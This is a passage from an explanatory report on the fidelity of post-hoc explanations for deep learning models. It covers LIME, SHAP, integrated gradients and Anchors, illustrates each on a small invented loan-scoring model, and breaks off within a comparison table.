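# Explanation fidelity: how explanations of deep learning systems select part of a model's information, and how unfaithful ones mislead

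## Post-hoc explanations and what fidelity means

A deep learning model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from a large set of numbers called weights. The program turns its input (an image, a sentence, a loan application) into a list of numbers and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products and applies a simple rule, such as replacing every negative sum with zero. The last layer's numbers are the output, for instance the probability that a patient has a disease, or a score for every word that might come next in a text. A training procedure sets the weights by running the model on many examples, comparing its outputs with the desired ones, and adjusting the weights slightly each time to reduce the errors.

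Anyone who has a model's weights can write out the whole calculation behind one output in school arithmetic, but the calculation is hard to read. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, suggested a strict test for fully understanding a model: a person must be able to take the input and the weights and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. A network with a billion weights, which is small for a language model, needs roughly a billion multiplications to produce one word. At one multiplication per second, that would take about 32 years. Size alone is enough to fail the test, and Lipton points out that a big enough decision tree or linear formula fails it too. Deep networks are also hard to understand because the numbers in their middle layers have no labels. An input may be labelled "monthly income", but the 3,071st number in the twelfth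 layer may not correspond to anything a person has a word for.

*Explainable Deep Learning* (Ras, Xie and colleagues, 2022) defines an explanation as any information that helps a user understand why a model shows some pattern of decisions, or how it reached a single decision. The form usually depends on the data. An explanation may be a coloured heatmap over an image, highlighted words in a text, or a set of rules for a table of attributes. Language models can also write reasons for their answers in prose.

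A **post-hoc explanation** is a short output from a separate procedure that queries or inspects a trained model without changing it. LIME and SHAP, two widely used procedures, return a number for each input feature. Lipton notes that this approach lets developers interpret an opaque model without giving up any of its predictive performance. The alternative is a model simple enough to serve as its own explanation, such as a small decision tree. Yang, Du and Hu (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning*, say that such models have full fidelity because the explanation and the model are the same object, and that no post-hoc explanation of a single decision is fully faithful.

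An explanation short enough to read has to leave out most of the model's calculation. *Explaining Explanations* (2018) describes the resulting trade-off, in which people cannot easily interpret the most accurate explanations and the most interpretable ones often have little predictive power. Because a separate procedure does the shortening, the explanation is not guaranteed to match the model.

### Fidelity and plausibility

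**Fidelity** is how accurately an explanation reflects the model it explains. The term "faithfulness" is also common in the literature for the same property, and "faithful" is the usual adjective. **Plausibility** is how convincing people find an explanation, whether or not it is true of the model.

An explanation can be faithful to a model without seeming plausible. Lipton discusses a model, described by Caruana and colleagues in 2015, that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals had treated asthmatic patients more aggressively and more of them had survived. The explanation "this patient's predicted risk is lower because she has asthma" is true of the model, but most doctors would think it was a mistake. It is also the explanation they most need to see, because a hospital that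 used the model to decide who gets treated first would give asthmatic patients less care, and their risk would no longer be low.

An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) give the example of a developer who trains a second model on explanations written by people, so that it produces similar text alongside the first model's predictions. The text will probably sound sensible, because the training rewards resemblance to what a person would say, but nothing in the training ties it to the calculation that produced the prediction. Lipton had already made the same complaint about a game-playing system whose verbal explanations came from a model trained on human players' remarks.

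Jacovi and Goldberg think that confusing plausibility with fidelity is dangerous. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, since it carries legal weight and gives the judge no reason to doubt it. They also argue that people cannot assess fidelity by whether an explanation looks good to them, which only shows that it is plausible, because anyone who understood the model well enough to check the explanation would not have needed it.

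An explanation can be useful without being faithful, though the two properties are easy to confuse. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with this system because the nicer-looking highlights accompany correct answers, even though every highlight misrepresents which words mattered to the model.

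### Where the term comes from

Researchers used the term "fidelity" in rule extraction, the effort to turn a trained neural network into if-then rules or a decision tree that a person can read. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, dates the effort to the end of the 1980s, when Gallant wrote a routine that extracted logical rules from a simple network so that an expert system could explain its inferences. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, reported that their rules closely reproduced the network's accuracy and were "human comprehensible". By 1995 Andrews and colleagues had listed fidelity as a criterion for judging extracted rules, along with accuracy, consistency and comprehensibility.

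Craven and Shavlik introduced a simple measure of fidelity in the mid-1990s in *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks*. Their algorithm, TREPAN, uses the network to classify examples, including artificial ones, and grows a decision tree from the results. At each step it expands the branch where doing so could most increase the tree's agreement with the network. They defined fidelity as the percentage of test examples on which the tree and the network give the same class, and reported it separately from accuracy, the percentage that the tree classifies correctly.

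Their results show why the separation matters. On a set of heart-disease records, the network was right 84.5% of the time, the tree was right 81.8% of the time, and the two agreed on 94.1% of patients. The network was therefore wrong about 15.5% of patients, but the tree disagreed with it on only 5.9%, so the tree must have repeated the network's mistake on at least 9.6%. Repeating those mistakes makes the tree a worse diagnostic tool, but a faithful explanation of the network should repeat them. On a DNA-sequence task, the tree was right on 87.6% of examples but agreed with the network on only 85.7%, so on at least 1.9% the tree was right and the network was wrong. Those examples raised the tree's accuracy but lowered its fidelity to the network.

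Zhou put the conflict into symbols. Let $f_N(x)$ be the network's answer for input $x$, $f_R(x)$ the answer from the extracted rules, and $h(x)$ the correct answer. Then

$$\text{fidelity} = 1 - \text{Prob}\,[f_R(x) \neq f_N(x)]$$

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \text{Prob}\,[f_R(x) \neq h(x)]$$

Wherever the network errs, its output $f_N(x)$ differs from the correct output $h(x)$, so the rules cannot match both. Rules with 100% fidelity reproduce the network's errors and therefore have exactly its accuracy. Zhou concluded that the field had been pursuing two different goals under one name. Fidelity should be ignored when the goal is a readable and accurate classifier, and accuracy should be ignored when the goal is to understand how the network works. Explanation, as this report uses the term, has the second goal.

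The word "faithful" has a separate history from "fidelity". Jacovi and Goldberg trace "faithful interpretability" to a 1985 paper by Harrington and colleagues and say that the 2016 paper on LIME reinforced it. The two terms were being used interchangeably by 2017, when Herman's *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* treated "high-fidelity" and "faithful" as synonyms. Herman also drew an early distinction between fidelity and plausibility, calling explanations "descriptive" if they match the model as closely as their form allows and "persuasive" if they give up some of that match to suit the user's knowledge and preferences. Herman worried that researchers who rank methods by how well people respond to them will drift towards persuasion without intending to.

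Jacovi and Goldberg's version of the distinction is still in use. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026), for instance, adopts it for a clinical task. But the terms are still used inconsistently. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) surveyed the mathematical definitions in use and found papers using several names for one property and one name for several properties. Their own survey groups "faithfulness" and "fidelity" under a single heading. Some authors use "fidelity" only in the narrower TREPAN sense of agreement between outputs. The broader sense also covers how the network reaches its outputs, since a tree could agree with the network on every test example and still reach its answers differently.

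Jacovi and Goldberg also argued that researchers should treat fidelity as a matter of degree. They reasoned that an explanation approximates the model and so loses information, which means the two will disagree on some inputs. A critic who looks for a counterexample will therefore find one for any method, and learn little from it. They proposed asking how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs, and whether that is enough for its intended use. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts this graded view.

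### A loan model small enough to check by hand

With a real network nobody can look up the right explanation. An invented model of three features avoids the problem, because its whole computation fits on one line. Each feature is 0 or 1: $a$ is 1 if the applicant has a high income, $b$ is 1 if the applicant has no missed payments, and $c$ is 1 if the applicant lives in a postcode that the model favours. The score is

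$$\text{score} = 0.1 + 0.2a + 0.1b + 0.4bc$$

and the lender approves the loan if the score is 0.45 or more. The last term adds 0.4 only when $b$ and $c$ are both 1, so a favoured postcode does nothing for an applicant who has missed payments.

| High income ($a$) | No missed payments ($b$) | Favoured postcode ($c$) | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | refuse |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | refuse |
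| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | refuse |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | refuse |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | approve |

The applicant (1,1,1) scores 0.8 and gets the loan. The lender's letter reads "Approved for income and payment record". It leaves out the postcode, although the approval depended on it. If only the postcode changes, the applicant (1,1,0) scores 0.4 and the lender refuses. The letter also cites income, which made no difference to the approval, because an applicant with a low income and the same two other features scores 0.6 and still gets the loan. Income moves the score by 0.2 but never across the 0.45 line, so it doesn't change any decision in the table. The letter sounds right because both facts are true of the applicant, both raise the score, and most people expect a lender to care about them.

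Under Craven and Shavlik's measure, the letter, read as the rule "approve when $a$ and $b$ are both 1", has a fidelity of 75% because it agrees with the model on six of the eight rows. The rule "approve when $b$ and $c$ are both 1" agrees on all eight. It loses the model's scores but none of its decisions, so how much an explanation loses depends partly on what it is supposed to explain. The 75% also depends on counting every row equally. If nearly all the high earners among the lender's applicants lived in favoured postcodes, and nearly all the low earners lived elsewhere, the two rows on which the first rule fails would rarely occur. That rule's measured fidelity could then approach 100% while it still attributed the postcode's effect to income.

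The same table helps distinguish errors of the model from errors of the explanation. The applicant (0,1,0) has a low income, no missed payments and an unfavoured postcode. She scores 0.2 and the lender refuses her. If she would have repaid the loan in full, the refusal is a **wrong prediction**, which is a fault in the model whether or not anyone explains it.

"Refused because of your postcode" is a **faithful explanation of a wrong prediction**. If $c$ is changed to 1, she scores 0.6 and gets the loan. She may well find the reason outrageous, but her objection is then to the model's use of her postcode, which the explanation correctly identifies. The explanation leaves out that the postcode counts only because her payment record is clean, and researchers disagree about whether such a partial explanation is acceptable.

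"Refused because of your low income" is an **unfaithful explanation**, because with $a$ changed to 1 she scores 0.4 and the lender still refuses her. She could spend two years getting a better-paid job because of that explanation and be refused again. The letter to the applicant (1,1,1) was also unfaithful, although the approval it explained may have been sound.

An explanation's fidelity does not depend on whether the prediction was right. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that researchers should not test fidelity against the reasons human annotators consider correct, because those reasons reflect what the model ought to do, and a method has to explain both right and wrong predictions. A convincing explanation also does not show that the prediction is right. In the user study reported in *HIVE* (2021), participants found 60% of the explanations for incorrect predictions convincing.

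## How explanation methods select part of a model's information

### Why explanations are selective

No readable explanation can include a model's whole calculation, and people also leave out most causes when they explain things to each other. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed research on everyday explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. He found that people rarely expect the complete cause of an event and are good at choosing one or two causes from a very large number. In one of his examples, the causal chain in a few-paragraph story about a fatal car accident contains more than 20 events and 30 causes, all relevant, but people cite only a few of them as the explanation.

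When people ask why something happened, they usually have an alternative in mind, which Miller calls a foil, and they look for a cause that separates the two. They prefer unusual causes to normal ones. "Faulty seals" is a better explanation of the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger than "there was oxygen in the atmosphere", because oxygen is present at every launch. They also like explanations with few causes. In an experiment by Read and Marcus-Newhall, participants read about a woman who had gained weight and felt tired and sick. They preferred the explanation that she was pregnant to the explanation that she had stopped exercising, had mononucleosis and had a stomach virus.

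Miller's review gives good reason to keep explanations short, but it is a weaker guide to what they should include. A method that keeps whichever causes people find most satisfying selects for plausibility. Human explainers also omit what their listeners already know, such as the presence of oxygen when explaining a fire, but a loan applicant doesn't know what is normal among the lender's other applicants. If the lender's letter credits her payment record and leaves out her postcode, she can't tell whether the postcode had no effect or was omitted because nearly everyone has a favoured one.

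### Where information drops out

The designer of an explanation method must first choose the units it will rank. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which describes a text by the words it contains and an image by its "super-pixels", which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. The model may use other information, such as word order or fine texture. The paper gives the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". No list of patches can explain that label, because the tint belongs to the whole photograph.

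The designer also chooses a form for the explanation, and the usual choice is a sum. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that six existing methods, including LIME, share the form

$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i z'_i$$

where $M$ is the number of units, $z'_i$ is 1 if unit $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent, and $\phi_i$ is the contribution of that unit. A unit contributes the same amount in this formula whatever else is present. The word "not" doesn't behave like that in a film review, since its effect depends on whether the next word is "good" or "bad".

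A sum over hundreds of words is still too long to read, so many methods keep only a fixed number of units, often written $K$.

The way an explanation is displayed can remove more information. When Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on photographs, they showed the patches that counted towards a class and greyed out everything else, which hid any evidence against the class. Ras and colleagues warn that practitioners can read the same heatmap differently, especially if they don't know which method produced it. In *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods*, Galinkin (2022) similarly points out that a doctor can't tell from a highlighted region of a medical image what in that region the model used.

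### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) fits a simple model, called a surrogate, to a complex model's behaviour around one input. It is model-agnostic because it needs only the complex model's outputs, not its weights. The procedure has five steps.

1. Split the input into units and write it as a row of 1s, one for each unit.
2. Make many altered copies by switching a random selection of units to 0, which means deleting words or greying out patches.
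3. Run the complex model on every copy and record its output.
4. Give each copy a weight that is larger the more closely the copy resembles the original.
5. Fit a simple model that predicts the recorded outputs from the 1s and 0s, with close copies counting most.

Ribeiro and colleagues write the goal as

$$\xi(x) = \underset{g \in G}{\text{argmin}} \; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $f$ is the complex model, $G$ is the set of permitted surrogates, and $\xi(x)$ is the one that LIME returns. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly the surrogate imitates the model near $x$, and $\Omega$ is a penalty for complexity. For a linear surrogate the loss is

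$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z, z'} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

where $z$ is an altered copy, $z'$ is its row of 1s and 0s, $D$ is a distance, and $\sigma$ is the **kernel width**, which sets how far the neighbourhood extends. The penalty $\Omega$ is zero if the surrogate uses at most $K$ units and infinite if it uses more. Finding the best $K$ units exactly would take too long, so LIME picks them with Lasso, a form of regression that drives weak coefficients to zero, and then refits the weights of those units by ordinary least squares.

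The loan model, $0.1 + 0.2a + 0.1b + 0.4bc$ for income ($a$), payment record ($b$) and postcode ($c$), shows what each setting does. For the approved applicant (1,1,1) there are only eight possible copies, so random sampling is unnecessary. If all eight have equal weight, the best linear fit is

$$0.2a + 0.3b + 0.2c$$

with an $R^2$ of 0.81. ($R^2$ is the share of the variation in the model's scores that the fit reproduces, so a perfect fit has an $R^2$ of 1.) The missing 0.19 is the interaction of $b$ and $c$. The fit adds 0.2 for a favoured postcode whatever the payment record, and it is wrong by 0.1 on every row. It still lands on the correct side of the 0.45 approval line seven times out of eight, but it gives the applicant (1,1,0) a score of 0.5, and the model refuses her with 0.4.

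Proximity weights change the coefficients. If each altered feature cuts a row's weight to a quarter, the three coefficients become 0.2, 0.42 and 0.32. As the neighbourhood shrinks further, they approach 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4, the amounts this applicant would lose if each feature changed alone. The equal-weight fit describes the average effect of a postcode across all kinds of applicants, while the narrow fit describes its effect for applicants like her. Someone who sees only the coefficients can't tell which fit produced them. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022) point out in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* that methods of this kind sometimes don't specify the region where the approximation holds, so it is unclear when an explanation of one input applies to another.

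With $K = 2$ the equal-weight version has to drop a feature, and two fits tie for the best result:

$$0.1 + 0.2a + 0.3b \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.1 + 0.3b + 0.2c$$

Both fits have an $R^2$ of 0.62, but only the second contains the postcode. The second gets all eight decisions right, while the first reproduces the rule in the lender's misleading letter and gets six right. $R^2$ doesn't distinguish them because it measures agreement with the scores, regardless of the approval line. The narrower neighbourhood does, because the postcode's coefficient there (0.32) is larger than income's (0.2).

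LIME normally samples its copies at random. *Green LIME* (2025) notes that the surrogate's training data therefore differs on each run unless the user fixes the random seed, and that the explanations can vary as a result. In a tie like this one, whether the applicant sees her postcode in the explanation could depend on chance.

A linear surrogate can't express an interaction between features at any kernel width. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the model is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest measuring how well the surrogate fits the model on the sampled copies and showing the user that figure.

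### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. Applied to a model, the features are the members and the winnings are the change in score between a **baseline**, in which every feature has the value that counts as "absent", and the actual input. The method switches the features from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time and records how much each switch changes the score. It repeats this for every possible order and averages the results. In symbols,

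$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $F$ is the set of all features and $v(S)$ is the score when only the features in $S$ have their actual values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before feature $i$.

The three features can be changed from the baseline (0,0,0) to the applicant's values (1,1,1) in six orders. Income adds 0.2 in all of them. The postcode adds 0.4 in the three orders where it comes after the payment record and nothing in the other three, so its average is 0.2. The payment record adds 0.5 if it comes after the postcode and 0.1 if it comes before, so its average is 0.3. The three averages add up to 0.7, the difference between the applicant's score of 0.8 and the baseline's 0.1.

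Lundberg and Lee argue for Shapley values from three properties. Local accuracy means that the contributions and the starting value $\phi_0$ add up to the model's output. Missingness means that a feature absent from the input gets a contribution of zero. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature's effect on the output grows or stays the same whichever other features are present, that feature's contribution doesn't fall. They prove that the only additive explanation with all three properties is the one whose contributions are the Shapley values. LIME's usual weights don't produce that explanation, so LIME violates local accuracy, consistency or both.

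The proof only compares additive explanations with each other, and an additive explanation can omit what a user needs to know. For example, a second lender might use the model $0.1 + 0.2a + 0.3b + 0.2c$, which has no interaction. The applicant (1,1,1) scores 0.8 there too, and her Shapley values are again 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2. At the second lender she could lose any one of her three advantages and still get the loan, because her score would not fall below 0.5. At the first lender she would be refused without the clean record or without the postcode. The two explanations are identical, so she cannot tell from them which situation she is in.

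The result also assumes a fixed method of filling in absent features. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), Lundberg and Lee's version, uses the model's average output over inputs that share the known features. This average is hard to compute, so they simplify it by assuming that features are independent and, optionally, that the model is linear. If all eight kinds of applicant are equally common, the average score is 0.35 and the SHAP values for (1,1,1) are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.15. These values are smaller than before because they add up to only 0.45, the amount by which her score exceeds the average.

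An exact calculation needs the model's output for every subset of features, which means 8 subsets for the loan model and over a billion for 30 features. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP estimates the values with LIME's regression, but replaces the proximity weights with

$$\pi(z') = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)}$$

where $|z'|$ is the number of features present. The weight is infinite when all features are present or all are absent, which forces the fit to match the model exactly at the input and at the baseline. Copies with nearly all or nearly none of the features get more weight than copies with about half of them.

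### Gradients and integrated gradients

A developer with access to a network's weights can avoid most of this sampling by using **gradients**. The gradient of the output with respect to a feature is the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes slightly, and training the network already involves computing similar quantities. Ras and colleagues describe the simplest gradient explanation, which multiplies each feature's gradient by its value and displays the results as a heatmap.

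If the loan formula also applies to values between 0 and 1, its gradients at (1,1,1) are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4, the same numbers that LIME approaches as its neighbourhood shrinks. Galinkin describes a more general result by Agarwal and colleagues, who compared a version of LIME for continuous data with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an input. They found that the two methods give the same explanation on average when they use the same random noise.

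The three gradients add up to 1.1, but the applicant's score is only 0.7 above the baseline. The sum is too high because the payment record and the postcode each get full credit for the 0.4 they produce together. Gradients can also give too little credit. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses the function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so $x$ gets no credit for an output that it produced by itself. Something similar can happen when a network already gives its answer a probability close to 1, because a small change to an important feature then barely moves the output.

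Their solution, **integrated gradients**, moves in a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the input $x$ and adds up the gradients along the way:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

A program approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at evenly spaced points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed 20 to 300 points, and up to 1,000 for a translation system. The attributions should add up to the difference between the model's outputs at the input and at the baseline, so the developer can check the sum and use more points if it is off. In the flat-function example, the line from 0 to 2 passes through the sloping part, so $x$ gets the full credit of 1.

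For the loan applicant, all three features equal $\alpha$ at each point on the line from (0,0,0) to (1,1,1). The gradient for the payment record is $0.1 + 0.4\alpha$, which averages 0.3, and the gradient for the postcode is $0.4\alpha$, which averages 0.2. The results equal the Shapley values here, but integrated gradients and Shapley values don't always agree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$, which returns the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0,0) and an input of (1,3). Integrated gradients assigns the whole output to $x_1$ because it is the smaller number all along the line. With Shapley values, the output stays at 0 until both features have switched, so the one that switches second gets all the credit. Averaged over the two orders, each feature gets half. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one result to the other seems "somewhat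 subjective".

Their formal reason for choosing the straight line is that it is the only path that always treats interchangeable features equally. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. They prove four replacement results, each showing that integrated gradients is the only method in some class that satisfies a particular set of axioms. A designer who relies on such a result has to accept both its axioms and the class of methods it compares.

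A feature whose value equals its baseline always gets zero, because the formula multiplies by $x_i - x'_i$. With a black image as the baseline, a common choice, the black parts of a photographed object get no credit, even if the network uses them to recognise the object. Sundararajan and colleagues also say they have not addressed interactions between features or the logic the network applies. Dasgupta and colleagues note that a plain gradient leaves out the output's starting level, so inputs with different outputs can share an explanation. For example, the loan applicants (0,1,1) and (1,1,1) have identical gradients but score 0.6 and 0.8.

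### Anchors

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) gave up the additive form because readers may apply an explanation of one input to others where it doesn't hold. LIME had given "not" a positive weight in a sentence containing "not bad". That weight was correct for the sentence, but a reader might also expect "not" to be positive in a sentence containing "not good".

An **anchor** is an if-then rule for one prediction. If an input satisfies the rule, the model almost always gives the same answer, whatever the rest of the input contains. In the film-review example the rule is that the text contains both "not" and "bad". A rule $A$ qualifies as an anchor if its precision is high enough:

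$$\text{prec}(A) = \mathbb{E}_{D(z|A)}\big[\mathbf{1}_{f(x)=f(z)}\big] \geq \tau$$

Among the altered inputs $z$ that satisfy the rule, this is the share for which the model gives the same answer as for the original $x$. Ribeiro and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.95. If several rules qualify, they prefer the one with the highest coverage, the probability that a sampled input satisfies the rule. *A Sea of Words* (2022), a mathematical analysis of Anchors for text, describes a rule with a coverage of 0.12, meaning 12% of the reviews in the dataset contain its words.

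The basic search begins with an empty rule and tries each condition that could extend it. It estimates the precision of every candidate by sampling, keeps the best and repeats until the rule's estimated precision passes the threshold with enough confidence. Most model queries go to the candidates that are hardest to tell apart. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) notes that the standard software looks for the shortest rule instead of measuring coverage, which can take a lot of computation. Short rules tend to cover more inputs.

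On the loan model, with all eight rows equally likely, the empty rule has a precision of 25% for the approved applicant, because the model approves two of the eight rows. Adding either the clean payment record or the favoured postcode raises precision to 50%, while adding income leaves it at 25%. Adding both the clean record and the postcode raises precision to 100%, with a coverage of 25%. The resulting rule consists entirely of the interaction that was missing from every additive explanation, but it omits the scores and income's effect on them.

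An anchor is sufficient for a prediction but may not be necessary. The applicant (0,0,0) has missed payments and lives in an unfavoured postcode. The rules "unfavoured postcode, therefore refused" and "missed payments, therefore refused" each have a precision of 100% and cover half the rows, but the software returns only one of them. If she gets the first and moves to a favoured postcode, the lender will refuse her again because of the missed payments.

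Precision also depends on the sampled inputs. If 96% of them had a favoured postcode, the rule "no missed payments, therefore approved" would have a precision of 96% and pass the threshold by itself. The explanation would then leave out the postcode, just as people leave out oxygen when they explain a fire, although the approval would depend on the postcode as much as before.

The Alan Turing Institute lists some practical limits of Anchors. The method has to divide continuous features such as income into bands, which can create arbitrary thresholds. It may also fail to find a usable rule if the precision requirement is strict or the model's behaviour is complicated.

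### Choosing the units, baseline, neighbourhood and K

Different settings produce different explanations of the same approval. The table gives the results for the applicant (1,1,1), including one Shapley calculation with a new baseline.

| Method and settings | High income | No missed payments | Favoured postcode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear fit, all rows weighted equally | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Linear fit, nearby rows weighted more | 0.2 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
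| Gradient | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0,0,0) | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Shapley values, baseline (0,0,0) | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Shapley values, average applicant as baseline | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| Shapley values, baseline (0,1,0) | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Anchor | not in the rule | in the rule | in the rule |

The baseline (0,1,0) is a refused applicant with a low income, a clean payment record and an unfavoured postcode. Compared with her, the payment record gets an attribution of zero because both applicants have the same one, and the postcode becomes the main reason. This baseline suits the question "why did I get the loan when she didn't?", and Miller's finding that people usually have a foil in mind is a good argument for choosing baselines this way. An average baseline suits a lender who wants to know what makes an applicant unusual. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend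 a neutral baseline, one with an output near zero and no signal of its own, so that the results describe only the input. They suggest a black image for object recognition. For text, they replace each word's numerical code with a row of zeros. This is not a valid input to a text network, but it works because training tends to give unimportant words codes close to zero.

Baselines also create inputs that mix real and absent features, and these may be unlike anything the model was trained on. Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that Shapley values could pick up errors from such mixtures. In *Anchors*, Ribeiro and colleagues tried to make the mixtures more natural by replacing an absent word with a similar word of the same part of speech. *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (2022) describes a cruder version of Anchors, which inserts a marker for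 an unknown word. It also points out that LIME removes every occurrence of a word together, while Anchors treats each occurrence separately. Removing every occurrence suits a question about vocabulary, but only separate treatment can show that one "not" in a review matters and another doesn't.

A narrow neighbourhood is closer to the individual case, and *Green LIME* recommends one when the model is highly non-linear. But a neighbourhood that is too small may lie entirely within a flat region and miss an important feature, as a plain gradient does. A developer who doesn't know the model's shape can hardly know how narrow to go. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) gives LIME's default width as $\frac{3}{4}\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of features, so the default doesn't depend on the model's shape. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of LIME's variants, describes OptiLIME, which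 chooses the width automatically by balancing fidelity against stability between runs.

A designer can also replace the linear surrogate with a more flexible one. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* reports that a curved surrogate, fitted to samples from a small ball around the input, matched the test models more closely and more consistently than standard LIME. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) describes the difficulty of keeping the surrogate simple enough to read but flexible enough to follow the model's local decision boundary.

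A small $K$ is useful because people will read the result and may spot a problem. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of the test posts. LIME's short list of words for one post included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. These few words showed that the classifier could not be trusted, despite its accuracy. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that $K$ could be as large as the user can handle, though they kept it constant in their experiments.

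A larger $K$ retains more of the model's information, but only in the units and form that the designer has chosen. On the loan model with equal weights, the best fit with one feature has an $R^2$ of 0.43, two features reach 0.62 and all three reach 0.81, the most that an additive fit of these features can reach. If the designer adds "no missed payments and a favoured postcode" as a single unit, that unit alone reaches 0.78, and together with income and the payment record it reproduces the model exactly. The right combination is harder to find when there are more features. The loan model has only three pairs to try, while a text of 100 different words has 4,950.

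## Deciding what an explanation must be faithful to

The three-feature fit to the loan model has an $R^2$ of 0.81, which measures how closely it follows the model's scores. An applicant who wonders whether moving house would get her the loan needs an explanation that matches the model's decisions. A regulator looking for discrimination needs one that holds in every group of applicants. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023) calls the idea of a purpose-free explanation the field's most important misconception, arguing that nobody can evaluate a method objectively until its purpose is fixed. To check whether an explanation is faithful, a developer first has to decide what it should match, on which inputs, for which people and how closely.

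### Scores, decisions and tolerance

Subhash and colleagues collected formal definitions that differ mainly in the inputs they cover. The widest averages over all of them:

$$\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} L\big(f(x), E(x)\big)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's output, $E(x)$ is the output that the explanation implies, and $L$ is some measure of agreement or error. Craven and Shavlik's percentage agreement is the version in which $L$ counts matching classes. A narrower definition, **local infidelity**, samples inputs $x'$ around the one being explained and compares the change that the explanation implies with the change in the model's output:

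$$\mathbb{E}_{x'}\Big[\big((x'-x)^{\top}\phi - (f(x')-f(x))\big)^2\Big]$$

where $\phi$ is the list of feature contributions. Lundberg and Lee's local accuracy is narrower still, since it only requires a match at $x$ itself.

An explanation can do well on one of these definitions and badly on another. The table below shows five explanations from the previous section, each interpreted as a formula for the loan score, with $a$ for high income, $b$ for no missed payments and $c$ for a favoured postcode. The Shapley formula adds the contributions to the baseline score of 0.1. The gradient formula starts from the applicant's score of 0.8 and subtracts the gradient of each absent feature.

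| Formula | Error for (1,1,1) | Largest error if one of her features changes | Average error, all rows | Largest error, all rows | Decisions matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income and payments: $0.1 + 0.2a + 0.3b$ | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 6 of 8 |
| Payments and postcode: $0.1 + 0.3b + 0.2c$ | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 8 of 8 |
| Three-feature fit: $0.2a + 0.3b + 0.2c$ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 7 of 8 |
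| Shapley values: $0.1 + 0.2a + 0.3b + 0.2c$ | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 6 of 8 |
| Gradient: $-0.3 + 0.2a + 0.5b + 0.4c$ | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 8 of 8 |

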